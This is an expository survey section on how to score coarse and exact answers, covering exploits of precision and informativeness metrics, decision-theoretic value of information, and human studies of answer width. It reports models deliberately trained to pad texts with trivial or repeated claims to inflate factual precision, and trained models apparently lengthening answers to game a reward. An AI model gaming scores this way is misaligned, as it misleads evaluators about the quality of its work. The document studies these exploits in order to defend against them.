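Evaluators sometimes subtract the blind respondent's score from everyone's. This makes scores easier to interpret, since zero then means no better than guessing, and it helps when comparing tests with different base rates. But subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change how respondents rank or which answer scores best.

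If a respondent also reads the name, no single set of base rates can offset what it gains by guessing, because a Russian-sounding name makes one country far more likely than it is across the whole test.

### An odd set of likely options

A score that counts possibilities treats every set of the same size alike. A respondent can therefore choose the options that are most common in the data, even if nothing else connects them.

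Ellinger and Groh's scale for places starts from 1,092 equally likely cities. Suppose that ten of these, such as London, Paris and New York, account for 30% of the births in a test. If the score accepted a set of cities as an answer, a list of all ten would have a gain of 0.67 when true. Without a penalty for wrong answers, giving this list for everyone would average 0.20 points, more than the 0.18 points for naming the right continent every time, even though it requires knowing nothing about the people in the test.

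With a 1-point penalty, the ten-city list averages −0.50 and would be worth giving only if the cities covered at least 60% of the births. With a data-based prior, the list averages 0.52 bits. Naming the right continent would average 1.5 bits if half the people came from one continent and a quarter from each of two others, so a respondent who knows the continent again scores higher on average than one who gives the list.

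The evaluator can also refuse sets that are neither a category nor an unbroken range, but this penalises some honest answers. Someone who remembers only that a year ended in 62 might reasonably say "1862 or 1962". Ellinger and Groh prevent the exploit by giving no credit to answers of the form "either A or B", which penalises some honest answers in a similar way.

### Padding with trivial claims

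Evaluators of long texts often report factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a source supports. Padding inflates this score. Adding eight trivial truths to a text with one true claim and one false claim raises its precision from 50% to 90%.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models can learn to game a score. For each of five people, they wrote one summary full of obvious facts and another that repeated easy facts and listed alternatives for uncertain ones. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct generate many more texts of both kinds from these examples. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model, to write this way when asked for an ordinary biography.

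They also proposed a remedy, called Core, which selects the claims that count towards precision. It has three steps:

- The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X is famous".
- Each claim c in the text gets a weight of −log P(c given those statements), as estimated by a language model. This is the surprise of the claim to someone who knows only the trivial facts.
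- A program picks the claims with the highest total weight, provided that no chosen claim implies another. It also leaves out claims that follow from the trivial statements.

Precision is then the share of chosen claims that have support. The table gives results for biographies and medical questions. FActScore scores the biographies by checking their claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE scores the medical answers by searching the web to check their claims.

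| Text | Biographies | Biographies with Core | Medicine | Medicine with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Without Core, GPT-2 appears far more factual than ordinary Mistral on biographies when GPT-2 states only obvious facts. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to get at least one fact right before it can repeat it. Core restores a sensible ranking in both subjects.

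Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding could hide mistakes. They took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and added sentences from the trained models. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

The weights also penalize a text that lists every alternative. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" would have a precision of 50% if counted separately. If the list of claims also includes "the coin lands heads and tails", Core selects that claim because it is more surprising than the other two combined. That claim is false, so the text scores zero.

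Core has drawbacks. It lowered the score of ordinary Mistral's medical answers by 12 points. It also depends on language models to judge surprise and implication, although three different models for judging implication gave very similar scores for ordinary biographies. Its weights only determine which claims are scored. A safe, vague claim that is selected, such as "born in the 20th century", counts as much as an exact date, so padding an answer with such claims can still raise its precision.

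Weighting each claim by its information when calculating precision would reduce this problem. In the earlier example about the woman born in 1962, the date carried 0.656 of information and London 0.393. If the date is wrong and the place is right, the weighted precision is 37%, regardless of how many trivial claims surround them. This method requires an information score for every claim, and those scores are often inaccurate.

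Padding can also raise the utility that Huang and colleagues use, because a trivially true claim earns as much as any other. Adding four trivial truths to each of their 2,280 unedited answers would raise the utility from 0.846 to 0.913, the score of their best method, without correcting any errors.

### Using the score as a training target

Exploits matter more when a developer trains a model on the score, because training can find them without anyone intending it. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) trained a model on a score for coarse answers in *InFact*. A correct answer at level j of the list scores 1/√j, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −1. An earlier training stage teaches the model to replace a coarse correct answer with a finer one, and a wrong answer with "I don't know".

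Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's informativeness on GRANOLA QA from 53.4 to 64.2 and its accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 70.1%. But the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%, so the model must have declined to answer about a third of the questions.

Cohen and colleagues also found signs of an exploit. They examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes, and in 13% of them the answers were much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the models had learned to treat length as a sign of information. This is plausible because two of the three sources of training data contain questions with several right answers, such as which awards someone has won, and the data ranks longer lists of correct answers as more informative. Because the sample contains only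 mistakes, it doesn't show how much longer the answers became overall.

The reward also favours vague answers more than its purpose suggests. In the running example, its expected value is 0.03 for the year, 0.35 for the decade and 0.43 for the century. In the test where 90% of people were born in the 20th century, giving that century for everyone would receive an average reward of 0.30. Vacuous answers do even better. "A music label" is the second entry in the GRANOLA-EQ list for Sarah Buxton's label, so it would receive 0.71 with no risk of error. A model would need to be more than 85% sure of the actual label for naming it to have a higher expected reward. The earlier training stage pushes towards finer answers, which may have kept the models from exploiting this.

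Ellinger and Groh didn't train on their utility score, which makes it harder to game, but they did use it to choose between training methods. For LFM, removing the "I don't know" examples from training raised accuracy on dates from 64.04% to 79.18% but cut utility from 8.31 to 1.41. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have favored the version that hadn't learned to abstain.

### Remedies and their costs

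Error penalties have their own drawback, because they can make refusing to answer look like an improvement. On questions about places, the trained Ministral got 6% wrong but left 62% unanswered, while the untrained model got 56% wrong and answered every question. Without a penalty, the untrained model scores 43.93 and the trained one 11.13. The trained model scores higher only when the penalty for an error is above 0.66.

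| Exploit | Measures it fools | Remedy | Cost or limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grain for every question | Plain accuracy | Report the best fixed grain beside each system | Needs known levels and separate questions for choosing the grain |
| Generic type | Plain accuracy, the preference rule, lists with a vacuous entry | Count only information beyond the question | Someone must decide what the question reveals |
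| Most common answer | Plain accuracy, level credit, gain with a uniform prior | Data-based prior | Can reward naming an answer the respondent thinks less likely; changes with the sample |
| Most common answer | The same | Error penalty | Fails if one answer is common enough; can favour refusals |
| Most common answer | The same | Baseline subtraction | Shows the size of the problem but leaves the ranking unchanged |
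| Odd set of options | Scores that count possibilities | Data-based prior, or accept only categories and ranges | The second option penalises honest answers such as "1862 or 1962" |
| Trivial or repeated claims | Factual precision, Huang and colleagues' utility | Remove duplicates and implied claims, and weight the rest by surprise | Depends on other models' judgments; lowers the scores of some honest texts |

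## Measuring what an answer is worth for a decision

A score can resist all these exploits and still reward answers that are useless to the person who asked. Suppose someone has to decide whether a woman was born before 1960, perhaps because a pension rule changes at that date. The answer "on 14 March" rules out 364 of every 365 days, but it doesn't help with the decision. For this user, the value of an answer is how much the expected payoff increases if they decide after hearing it instead of before.

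Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, write this value as

v(p, q) = E_p[u(a*(p), x)] − E_p[u(a*(q), x)].

Here q is the user's belief before the answer and p is the belief afterwards. The payoff from action a is u(a, x) when the exact answer is x, and a*(p) is the best action for someone with belief p. The first term is the expected payoff of the action the user now prefers. The second is the expected payoff, under p, of the action the user would have taken without the answer. If payoffs are in money, v is the most the user could have paid for the answer without regretting it.

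Suppose the user thinks every year from 1950 to 1969 is equally likely, gets 1 point for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one, and would otherwise toss a coin. The table assumes the user takes each answer as true.

| Answer | Information (bits) | Chance of a right decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 20th century | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| the 1950s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1958–1967 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
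| 1955–1964 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1962 | 4.32 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| on 14 March | 8.51 | 0.50 | 0 |

The three ten-year answers each carry one bit, but their values for the decision range from zero to the maximum. "1962" carries four times as much information as "the 1950s" but is no more useful for the decision.

An evaluator who knows the true date can instead use the payoff that the user actually gets, so false answers get a score too. If the woman was born in 1962, the false answer "1963" still leads to the right decision and gains 0.5 points over a coin toss, while "1958" leads to the wrong decision and loses 0.5. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a penalty for errors, because it follows from the payoffs of the decision.

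However, scoring answers by their value for a single decision does not discourage invented detail. The respondent in the running example is 90% sure of the 1960s and 5% sure of the day. "14 March 1962" and "the 1960s" lead this user to the same decision, so they have the same expected value, although the first is almost certainly false. Their values would differ greatly for someone who wanted to send a birthday card.

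### When one source is better for every user

David Blackwell's theorem, which he first proved in 1951 and generalised in 1953, identifies when users with different decisions must agree. It compares whole sources of answers, such as two reference books, rather than single answers. One source is worth at least as much as another in every decision exactly when someone who sees only the first source's answers could reproduce the second's, adding random noise if necessary.

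A source that always gives the correct year is worth at least as much as one that always gives the correct decade, because a user who hears "1962" can work out "the 1960s" and act on that alone. The harder part of the theorem is the converse. If one source's answers cannot be converted into a second source's answers in this way, the second source is worth more for at least one decision.

When sources have categories that cut across each other, no single ranking of them holds for every user. Suppose one source gives decades and another gives the ranges 1945–1954, 1955–1964 and 1965–1974. The table shows the average chance of a right decision for two users with the same prior over the years 1950 to 1969.

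| Source | Average information (bits) | Born before 1960? | Born before 1955? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Decades | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1945–1954, 1955–1964, 1965–1974 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Exact years | 4.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The source with the shifted ranges conveys more bits on average than the one with decades, but it is worse for the user whose cutoff is 1960. A source that gives exact years is at least as good as either for both users.

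Under the theorem, a finer source never does worse on average, but a single finer answer can still be worth less than a coarser one. The answer "1955–1969" raises the chance that the woman was born in 1960 or later from 0.50 to 0.67, so it is worth 0.17 to the first user. The finer answer "1955–1964" leaves that chance at 0.50 and is worth nothing to the same user. Decision value can therefore fail the test that a finer true answer never earns less than a coarser one.

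The theorem also doesn't settle whether a model should coarsen its answers when it is unsure. Suppose one model always names a year, while another names a year when it is confident and a decade otherwise. A user of the first model can convert any year to a decade but can't tell which years are doubtful. The second model's decade answers reveal that doubt but omit its best guess at the year, so neither user can reconstruct the other's answers. A reply such as "the 1960s, probably 1962" gives both the doubt and the best guess, so it is at least as useful as either model's answer to a user who interprets it correctly and doesn't mind the extra words.

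### Measures of information that match a decision

Some measures of information don't match the value of news in any decision. Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid if it does match one, and they prove that the valid measures are exactly those with three properties:

- News that leaves beliefs unchanged scores zero.
- No news scores below zero.
- When someone receives two pieces of news, the expected total doesn't depend on which comes first.

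The fall in entropy fails the second condition because a surprising correction can leave a listener less certain. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's simpler measure, 1 − P(A), fails the third because the total score can depend on the order in which the listener learns the facts. If twenty years spanning two decades are equally likely, learning the decade scores 0.5 and then learning the year scores 0.9, for a total of 1.4. Learning the year first scores 0.95, and learning the decade then adds nothing.

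Because of this failure, a respondent paid 1 − P(A) for each statement would earn more by giving the decade first and the year later. Frankel and Kamenica study a seller who must eventually reveal everything but can delay some of it. They show that, among payment rules that are never negative and give nothing when beliefs don't change, only valid measures never reward delay. The logarithmic measure gives 4.32 bits in total for the year, however many steps the respondent takes.

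Divergence, which equals −log P(A) when the listener takes an answer as true, is valid. It corresponds to a decision in which the listener states a probability for every possible exact answer and receives a payoff equal to the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. A listener who hears "the 1950s" can raise the probability of each of those ten years from 1/20 to 1/10, which adds one bit to the payoff whichever of them is right. Hearing "1955–1964" also adds one bit.

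For a more concrete example, suppose a gambler spreads all her money over the twenty years at fair odds. Either answer lets her end up with twice as much as she would without it. Frankel and Kamenica trace this foundation for entropy to a 1956 paper by Kelly. They also mention that the same measure arises when someone chooses a code to make messages as short as possible on average.

People usually ask for a birth year for some purpose other than betting on every possible year. For questions with two possible answers, Frankel and Kamenica show how the logarithmic measure relates to ordinary yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, the user acts if the probability of "yes" is above a cutoff r. Information that moves the probability from q to p is worth |p − r| if r lies between q and p, and nothing otherwise. With a cutoff of 0.5, going from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, while going from 0.51 to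 0.9 is worth nothing because the user would have acted anyway.

Every decision about a two-way question is equivalent to some mixture of these simple decisions. An even spread of cutoffs gives the squared change in probability, (p − q)², up to a constant. The logarithmic measure gives a cutoff r a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)), so a cutoff of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. It therefore gives most weight to users who act on a slight suspicion or only when almost certain. The weights add up to infinity, so no actual population of users could have exactly this mixture of cutoffs.

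### The decision behind a question

Linguists began to consider the questioner's decision while trying to explain what counts as a complete answer. "Where can I buy stamps?" sometimes calls for one nearby shop and sometimes for every shop in town. In *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, Robert van Rooij (then spelled van Rooy) argues that the questioner's decision determines which answer is needed. Someone with an unstamped letter needs one shop, while someone compiling a directory needs them all.

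Van Rooy's *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003) develops the general account. People ask questions to help them decide what to do, so an answer's usefulness depends on the decision. Linglib's summary of the paper, *Van Rooy (2003)*, lists one ordering that ranks answers by relevance and another that ranks questions. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) groups this work with Benz (2006), who also holds that a good answer resolves the questioner's decision problem.

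The same answer can then deserve different credit depending on what the questioner needs it for. If someone asks "When was she born?" only to learn whether the woman was born before 1960, "the 1960s" is a complete answer. It is much less useful to someone filling in a passport form, which requires her exact date of birth.

Van Rooij adds that the measure depends heavily on how the questioner makes decisions, because some questioners can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. Such people might instead choose the action with the best worst case. The answer "1958–1967" is worth 0.3 to the user who maximises expected payoff, but it gives someone who follows the worst-case rule no reason to prefer either option, since both could still be wrong.

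### When the evaluator doesn't know the decision

A benchmark rarely records why anyone would ask its questions. When it doesn't, the evaluator can average over plausible decisions, let the model ask the user, or infer the purpose from the question.

#### Averaging over decisions

Suppose the cutoff is equally likely to be any year from 1951 to 1969, and a right decision still earns 1 point. The second column of figures below shows the average value. In the last column, the stakes also vary, since some users lose more by wrongly saying "yes" than by wrongly saying "no". If the stakes are spread evenly, the average value is proportional to the squared change in the probability of "yes".

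| Answer | Information (bits) | Average value, equal stakes | Average squared change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 1950s | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.088 |
| 1955–1964 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 1962 | 4.32 | 0.13 | 0.104 |
| on 14 March | 8.51 | 0 | 0 |

"1955–1964" is still worth nothing when the stakes are equal, because it is centred on the middle of the prior and so never changes which guess is better, whatever the cutoff. With varied stakes, it is worth a quarter as much as "the 1950s". "1962" does little better than the decade because it is also close to the middle. Over all twenty years, a source that always names the right year averages 0.26 with equal stakes, twice as much as one that always names the decade.

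*Probability Contracts* (2026) studies decisions in which the user can say "yes", say "no" or take a penalty for deferring. It proves that the expected Brier score, which is the average squared error of a stated probability, equals the user's average loss when deferral penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Because this is an average, a better Brier score can still mean a higher loss for users with a particular penalty. In a test at 99 penalties, the paper compared averaging two of a model's probabilities with picking one of them at random. Averaging always gives an equal or better Brier score in expectation, but in every configuration it did better at some penalties and worse at others.

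An evaluator who averages an answer's value over several decisions should therefore publish those decisions and their weights, so that users with unusual needs can reweight them. Averaging this way replaces a prior over answers with a prior over users, which is no easier to justify but may be easier to discuss with the people concerned.

#### Asking the user

A model can ask what the answer is for, but this takes up the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model ask only when the expected gain in utility exceeds the burden on the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when that burden was high.

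People seem to follow a similar rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), participants asked more clarifying questions when they were less certain, especially when a complete answer was burdensome to give. A model based on expected regret, the loss from acting without the missing information, explained this interaction better than versions that left out either factor.

Asking about the user is worthwhile only if the reply could change the answer. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) proves this for a sender choosing a message for an unknown receiver. Even a question that identifies the receiver well has no value if the same message is best for every type of receiver. For example, a model that is certain of the exact date and can state it in three words needn't ask why the user wants it. The user's purpose matters when the model is unsure and has to choose between "1962" and "the 1960s".

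#### Inferring the purpose from the question

A question's wording often reveals enough about what the asker needs to know. Someone who asks "Was she old enough to vote in 1980?" has a cutoff in mind, and the respondent can say which side of it she falls on.

*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) describes how people make such inferences. In one of its 30 short scenarios, a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" would answer the literal question. In an earlier experiment, 52% of replies also named the closest alternative, such as iced coffee, 18% named a similar but less useful option, such as soda, 10% listed everything, and 20% offered no alternative.

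Their model of the respondent infers which decisions would have led someone to ask the question. It then picks a reply by combining the questioner's expected payoff with a divergence term for informativeness. An evaluator could combine the two the same way, so that a mistaken guess about the user's purpose wouldn't reduce the score of a precise, true answer to zero. When Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose the goals and possible replies, the model fitted people's choices about as well as the hand-specified version. It had more trouble judging whether a reply was literally true, so an evaluator would still need a separate check on accuracy.

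### Scoring language models by decisions

Some evaluations observe what readers do instead of using the formula. An early example, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama 2 7B to write texts from which readers could make well-calibrated predictions. In *LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated the distribution of quantities such as what customers would pay, and the researchers scored each estimate by the prices, product ranges or stock levels it led to. They found that Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, could be a misleading guide to which estimates led to good decisions.

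Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, judged market reports by the trades readers made from them. They collected 30 days of transcripts from professional financial news channels and had GPT-4o write alternative reports. One set covered stocks with large recent price changes, trading volume or institutional buying and selling, and another covered the companies the journalists had mentioned. Three language models and three experienced human investors read the reports without any other material. They picked only the stocks they felt confident would rise or fall by that day's close (after a morning brief) or by the next day's opening (after a closing report). A predicted rise counted as right if the price rose by more than 0.55%, and a predicted fall if it fell by more than 0.50%.

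The table gives the average accuracy of the three investors in each group.

| Report and readers | Journalists' report | GPT-4o, stocks chosen from market data | GPT-4o, journalists' stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, models | 42.0% | 45.2% | 44.5% |
| Morning, people | 36.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Closing, models | 61.9% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| Closing, people | 46.9% | 57.8% | 54.8% |

The journalists' closing reports were the best of the three for the models and the worst for the people. No single ranking of the sources fits both groups, because the readers differed in what they could do with the same text.

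The human results are fragile, however. One investor scored 75% with the GPT-4o closing reports based on market data. Without that person, the average for those reports is 49.2%, the same as for the journalists' reports. The human investors also made only about four trades from each of those reports, so a few lucky trades could have had a large effect.

The study's measure, the accuracy of trades, is also narrower than the value of information. The study has no group that traded without a report, so the table shows which texts led to more accurate trades but not how much any text improved on having none. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how many trades a reader made. The models averaged about 17 trades after reading the journalists' morning briefs, compared with 5 after reading GPT-4o's briefs based on market data. A reader with slightly lower accuracy and three times as many trades might earn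 more or lose more, depending on the size of the price movements.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closer to the problem of coarse answers by testing what models leave out when they keep replies short. Its benchmark has 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. For each question, an answer key lists two or three critical items, meaning information that would change the decision or protect the user. Five models answered the questions with and without a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers".

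For every model, the note raised the share of answers missing at least one critical item, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. But short answers didn't have to omit the important part. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied in 23 words and still included the advice to place it at least 20 feet from the house.

Cahyono then had GPT-6 Luna play the user and state a plan after reading each reply. In every condition, between 20% and 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed, even when many answers had lost critical items. A capable reader can fill such gaps from its own knowledge. In the formula, a warning has little value for a reader whose belief q already includes it. A person who doesn't know that generators produce carbon monoxide might have made a much worse plan, but the study had no human readers.

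Huang, Wang and Chen recommend language models as standard readers because the models' decisions are easier to reproduce than people's, which helps when comparing systems. But the models in their study ranked the closing reports differently from the people, and Cahyono's model reader may have had more knowledge than the users it represented. An evaluator who uses a model as the reader should first check, on a sample of questions, that the answers that improve the model's decisions also improve people's.

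## What people prefer when shown coarse and exact answers

An evaluator who doesn't know what decision an answer will be used for can show people several answers and ask which they prefer. People can reward accuracy only if they have seen the correct answer. Otherwise, they have to judge by how exact and plausible each answer looks.

### Narrow misses and wide hits

In 1995, Yaniv and Foster published three studies in which people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. Their 1997 paper describes one question, which asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the correct number was 159, and said which was better. About 90% chose "140–150", although only "50–300" contains 159.

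Scores that give every false answer zero can't reproduce this choice, but two of the scores for numerical ranges can. If the evaluator asks for 90% ranges, Winkler's score, on which lower is better, is 190 for the narrow range and 250 for the wide one. Yaniv and Foster's own loss favours the narrow range whenever its weight on width, w, is above 0.42.

In an earlier experiment, which Yaniv and Foster outlined in 1990, participants imagined being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later compares them with the truth. For federal spending on education in 1987, one aide said "$20 to 40 billion" and the other "$18 to 20 billion"; the correct figure was $22.5 billion. Participants chose which aide they would rather consult in future. In the same paper, Yaniv and Foster also ask readers to compare two guesses at the age of a 39-year-old. The table shows the settings at which each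 score ranks the narrow miss higher.

| Question | Correct answer | Wide hit | Narrow miss | Yaniv and Foster's loss prefers the miss if w is | Winkler's score prefers the miss if the requested level is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN members | 159 | 50–300 | 140–150 | above 0.42 | below 92% |
| Education spending ($ billion) | 22.5 | 20–40 | 18–20 | above 0.60 | below 72% |
| Age | 39 | 25–40 | 40–42 | above 0.28 | below 85% |

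Pairs like these let an evaluator set bounds on the weight people give to width. If people's preferences follow the loss, nine out of ten have a w above 0.42. If most of them also preferred the aide who said "$20 to 40 billion", their w would be below 0.60. Yaniv and Foster report that their model predicted the senators' preferences, but their 1990 paper gives no percentages.

In all three examples, the midpoint of the narrow range is also closer to the truth, so someone who ignored the widths and compared only the midpoints would choose the narrow range every time. For the United Nations, the midpoints are 145 and 175, which miss by 14 and 16. A cleaner test would compare "140–150" with "20–270", which has the same midpoint. The senators' task also measures something slightly different from the quality of an answer, because a near miss can be a sign that an aide will do well next time.

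People may care whether the truth falls inside the range, as well as how far it is from the middle. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that wide ranges can seem less informative when a forecaster issues them but better in retrospect, because they cover more outcomes. One question it raises is whether a forecaster would look more correct after widening a temperature forecast to 8–17 °C. Its hypothesis is that people see an outcome just outside a range as different in kind from one just inside. If that is right, a score should include a bonus for ranges that contain the truth. Yaniv and Foster's loss has no such bonus, since it changes smoothly as the truth crosses the edge of the range.

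This idea is compatible with the United Nations result. A forecast of 8–17 °C still helps someone decide what to wear, whereas "50–300" conveys almost nothing about the number of countries. People may value a hit only when the range is narrow enough to be useful.

### How people set the width of their own estimates

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster studied the people who produce estimates. They gave the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people and asked for the width of their estimates in three ways.

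The first group, students at the University of Chicago, saw several scales for each question, from a single interval covering the whole range to very fine divisions. They marked one interval on whichever scale they liked, answering as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Their intervals contained the correct answer 55% of the time. The second group gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the correct answer, and 43% of those ranges did. The third group gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error, and the resulting ranges contained the correct answer 45% of the time.

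Asking for 95% certainty did not significantly change how wide people made their ranges. To be right 95% of the time, the typical person in the group asked for that certainty would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, and even the best-calibrated person 5 times as wide. One of Yaniv and Foster's examples is an estimate of 200–260 million for the US population. Widening it fivefold gives 80–380 million, and widening it 17 times gives a range that starts below zero and ends at 740 million. Students shown such ranges in class often call them worthless.

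The people who chose from scales adjusted the coarseness of their answers to what they knew. The table compares their actual hit rates with the rates they would have had if they had used the same scale for every question. The widths are for a question about a date.

| Scale | Hit rate when people chose this scale | Hit rate if they had used it for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 100% | 100% |
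| Century | 51% | 67% |
| 50 years | 37% | 43% |
| Decade | 46% | 24% |
| 5 years | 55% | 13% |
| Exact year | 56% | 5% |

People were right 56% of the time when they chose to give an exact year, but would have been right only 5% of the time if they had always given one. They therefore kept precise answers for the questions they knew well. They made their other answers just coarse enough to stay right about half the time, and they used the whole range for only 16% of the questions.

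The width of an answer was a good guide to its likely error. Yaniv and Foster correlated the logarithms of width and error across questions for each person, and the average correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three groups. In the first group, the error was more than ten times the width in only 1.8% of cases. Someone who answers with a decade may well be off by ten or twenty years but is very unlikely to be off by more than a hundred.

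These data also give a rough value for w. Under Yaniv and Foster's loss, the best width is the expected error divided by w, so the ratio of error to width estimates w. The typical ratio was 0.70 for the scales, 1.08 for the 95% ranges and 0.71 for the plus-or-minus estimates. The true w could be lower, because overconfident people expect smaller errors than they make, or higher, because these figures are medians and a few large errors would raise a mean. But values between about 0.7 and 1.1 fit the United Nations choice, which requires a w above 0.42, and are well above the 0.24 that would make someone with a normal belief give 90% ranges. An evaluator who wants ranges that nearly always contain the truth therefore wants ranges that most people don't give and, on this small amount of evidence, don't prefer to receive.

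People also tend to prefer detail when the answers are categories. Yaniv and Foster cite a 1993 study by the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, who described a person to participants and asked which group the person belonged to. Participants often picked a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a wider one that included it, such as the natural sciences. In one experiment they did so even though the wider category had the higher expected payoff.

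### A minimum of confidence and a minimum of detail

Memory research describes in more detail how speakers choose a grain. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, had people answer each question twice, once with a narrow range and once with a wide one. For example, they asked for a 3-year and a 10-year period containing Boris Becker's last win in the Wimbledon final. Participants then went back over their answers and chose which of each pair to give, imagining they were expert witnesses before a government committee. In a later experiment, participants earned money for correct answers, and more for correct narrow ones.

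Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, summarise results showing that people chose the narrow answer for about 55% of the questions and the wide one for the rest. Raising the payment for detail made them choose narrow answers more often. A simple rule, in which people give the narrow answer if their confidence in it exceeds a personal threshold, matched about 90% of the choices. A rule in which they compare the expected utilities of both answers matched 76%.

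When there are more than two grains to choose from, a speaker following the threshold rule gives the finest answer that reaches the required confidence. A risk–coverage curve selects answers the same way. The rule describes how people speak, not what their listeners want, so its success doesn't show that utilities are a bad way to grade answers. But it does mean that people may not respond to a scoring formula exactly as its designer intends.

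Because speakers can choose how coarse their answers are, accuracy can also be a misleading measure of what they remember. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Fisher, in which people recalled a filmed robbery either soon after seeing it or 40 days later. People made as many statements after the delay, and about 90% were correct both times. But the later statements were vaguer, so accuracy did not reflect what people had forgotten.

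#### When the two aims conflict

Under the threshold rule, someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* came out would have to say something like "sometime between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure. Ackerman and Goldsmith doubted that people would do this, and proposed that speakers also apply a minimum standard of informativeness. That standard varies with the question and the setting. A range 100 wide would be far too precise for the population of New York and far too vague for the number of players on a hockey team. People also expect a more exact answer to "When were you born?" on an insurance form than in casual conversation.

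To test this, Ackerman and Goldsmith first asked three judges to look at six possible answers to each question, ordered from precise to extremely coarse, and mark the point at which the answers became unacceptably coarse. The judges' marks differed by less than one step on average. The researchers then chose 20 questions that most people could answer correctly at the coarsest acceptable width and 20 that most people couldn't.

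Twenty-four psychology students answered all 40 questions with ranges of any width, aiming to be as helpful as possible to a friend, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then answered again with the widest acceptable ranges. The table shows the averages.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the coarsest acceptable width | 70% | 25% |
| Correct at the width they chose | 63% | 37% |
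| Confidence at the width they chose | 71% | 60% |

The students could have widened their ranges until they were equally sure of every answer, but on the harder questions they stopped well short of that. Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated each student's confidence threshold in two ways, averaging 69% and 71%. By these estimates, students' confidence was below their own threshold for 45% to 56% of their answers to the harder questions, compared with 27% to 35% for the easier ones.

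Dorst and Mandelkern argue in a joint post that low hit rates are too quickly taken as a sign of overconfidence, because people who give narrow ranges may be trading accuracy for informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith's results suggest that people are overconfident and also make this trade. On the harder questions, the students were 60% confident and 37% correct, so they overestimated themselves by 23 points. But they also gave these answers despite being 11 points less confident in them than in their answers to the easier questions.

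The students may have treated a low confidence rating as a warning to the listener and so felt free to give exact answers. In a second experiment, Ackerman and Goldsmith removed the ratings, and a new group of students gave answers of nearly the same width and accuracy.

In another experiment, Ackerman and Goldsmith allowed people to answer "don't know". They conclude that people can use this reply to avoid giving an answer that is either too doubtful or too vague. An evaluator who requires a substantive answer to every question will therefore push respondents with little knowledge towards details they don't believe, even if the score gives credit for coarse answers.

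Evaluators could also use the minimum standard to handle answers that are true but nearly empty. A panel could mark the coarsest acceptable answer to each question, as the three judges did, and the evaluator could score anything vaguer as an abstention. For answers that meet the standard, a logarithmic measure seems to match people's sense of detail. Ackerman and Goldsmith measured grain by the logarithm of the width because, they say, Yaniv and Foster's 1995 results showed that it approximates how people judge differences in informativeness. With raw width, narrowing an answer from 100 years to 90 would count as much as narrowing it from 11 years to 1.

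### Precision as a cue for readers who don't know the truth

The people who chose "140–150" knew the answer was 159. Someone who asks a real question usually doesn't know the answer. Yaniv and Foster note that this affects a speaker's incentives, because listeners can reward an informative answer immediately but can reward an accurate one only after they learn the truth, if they ever do.

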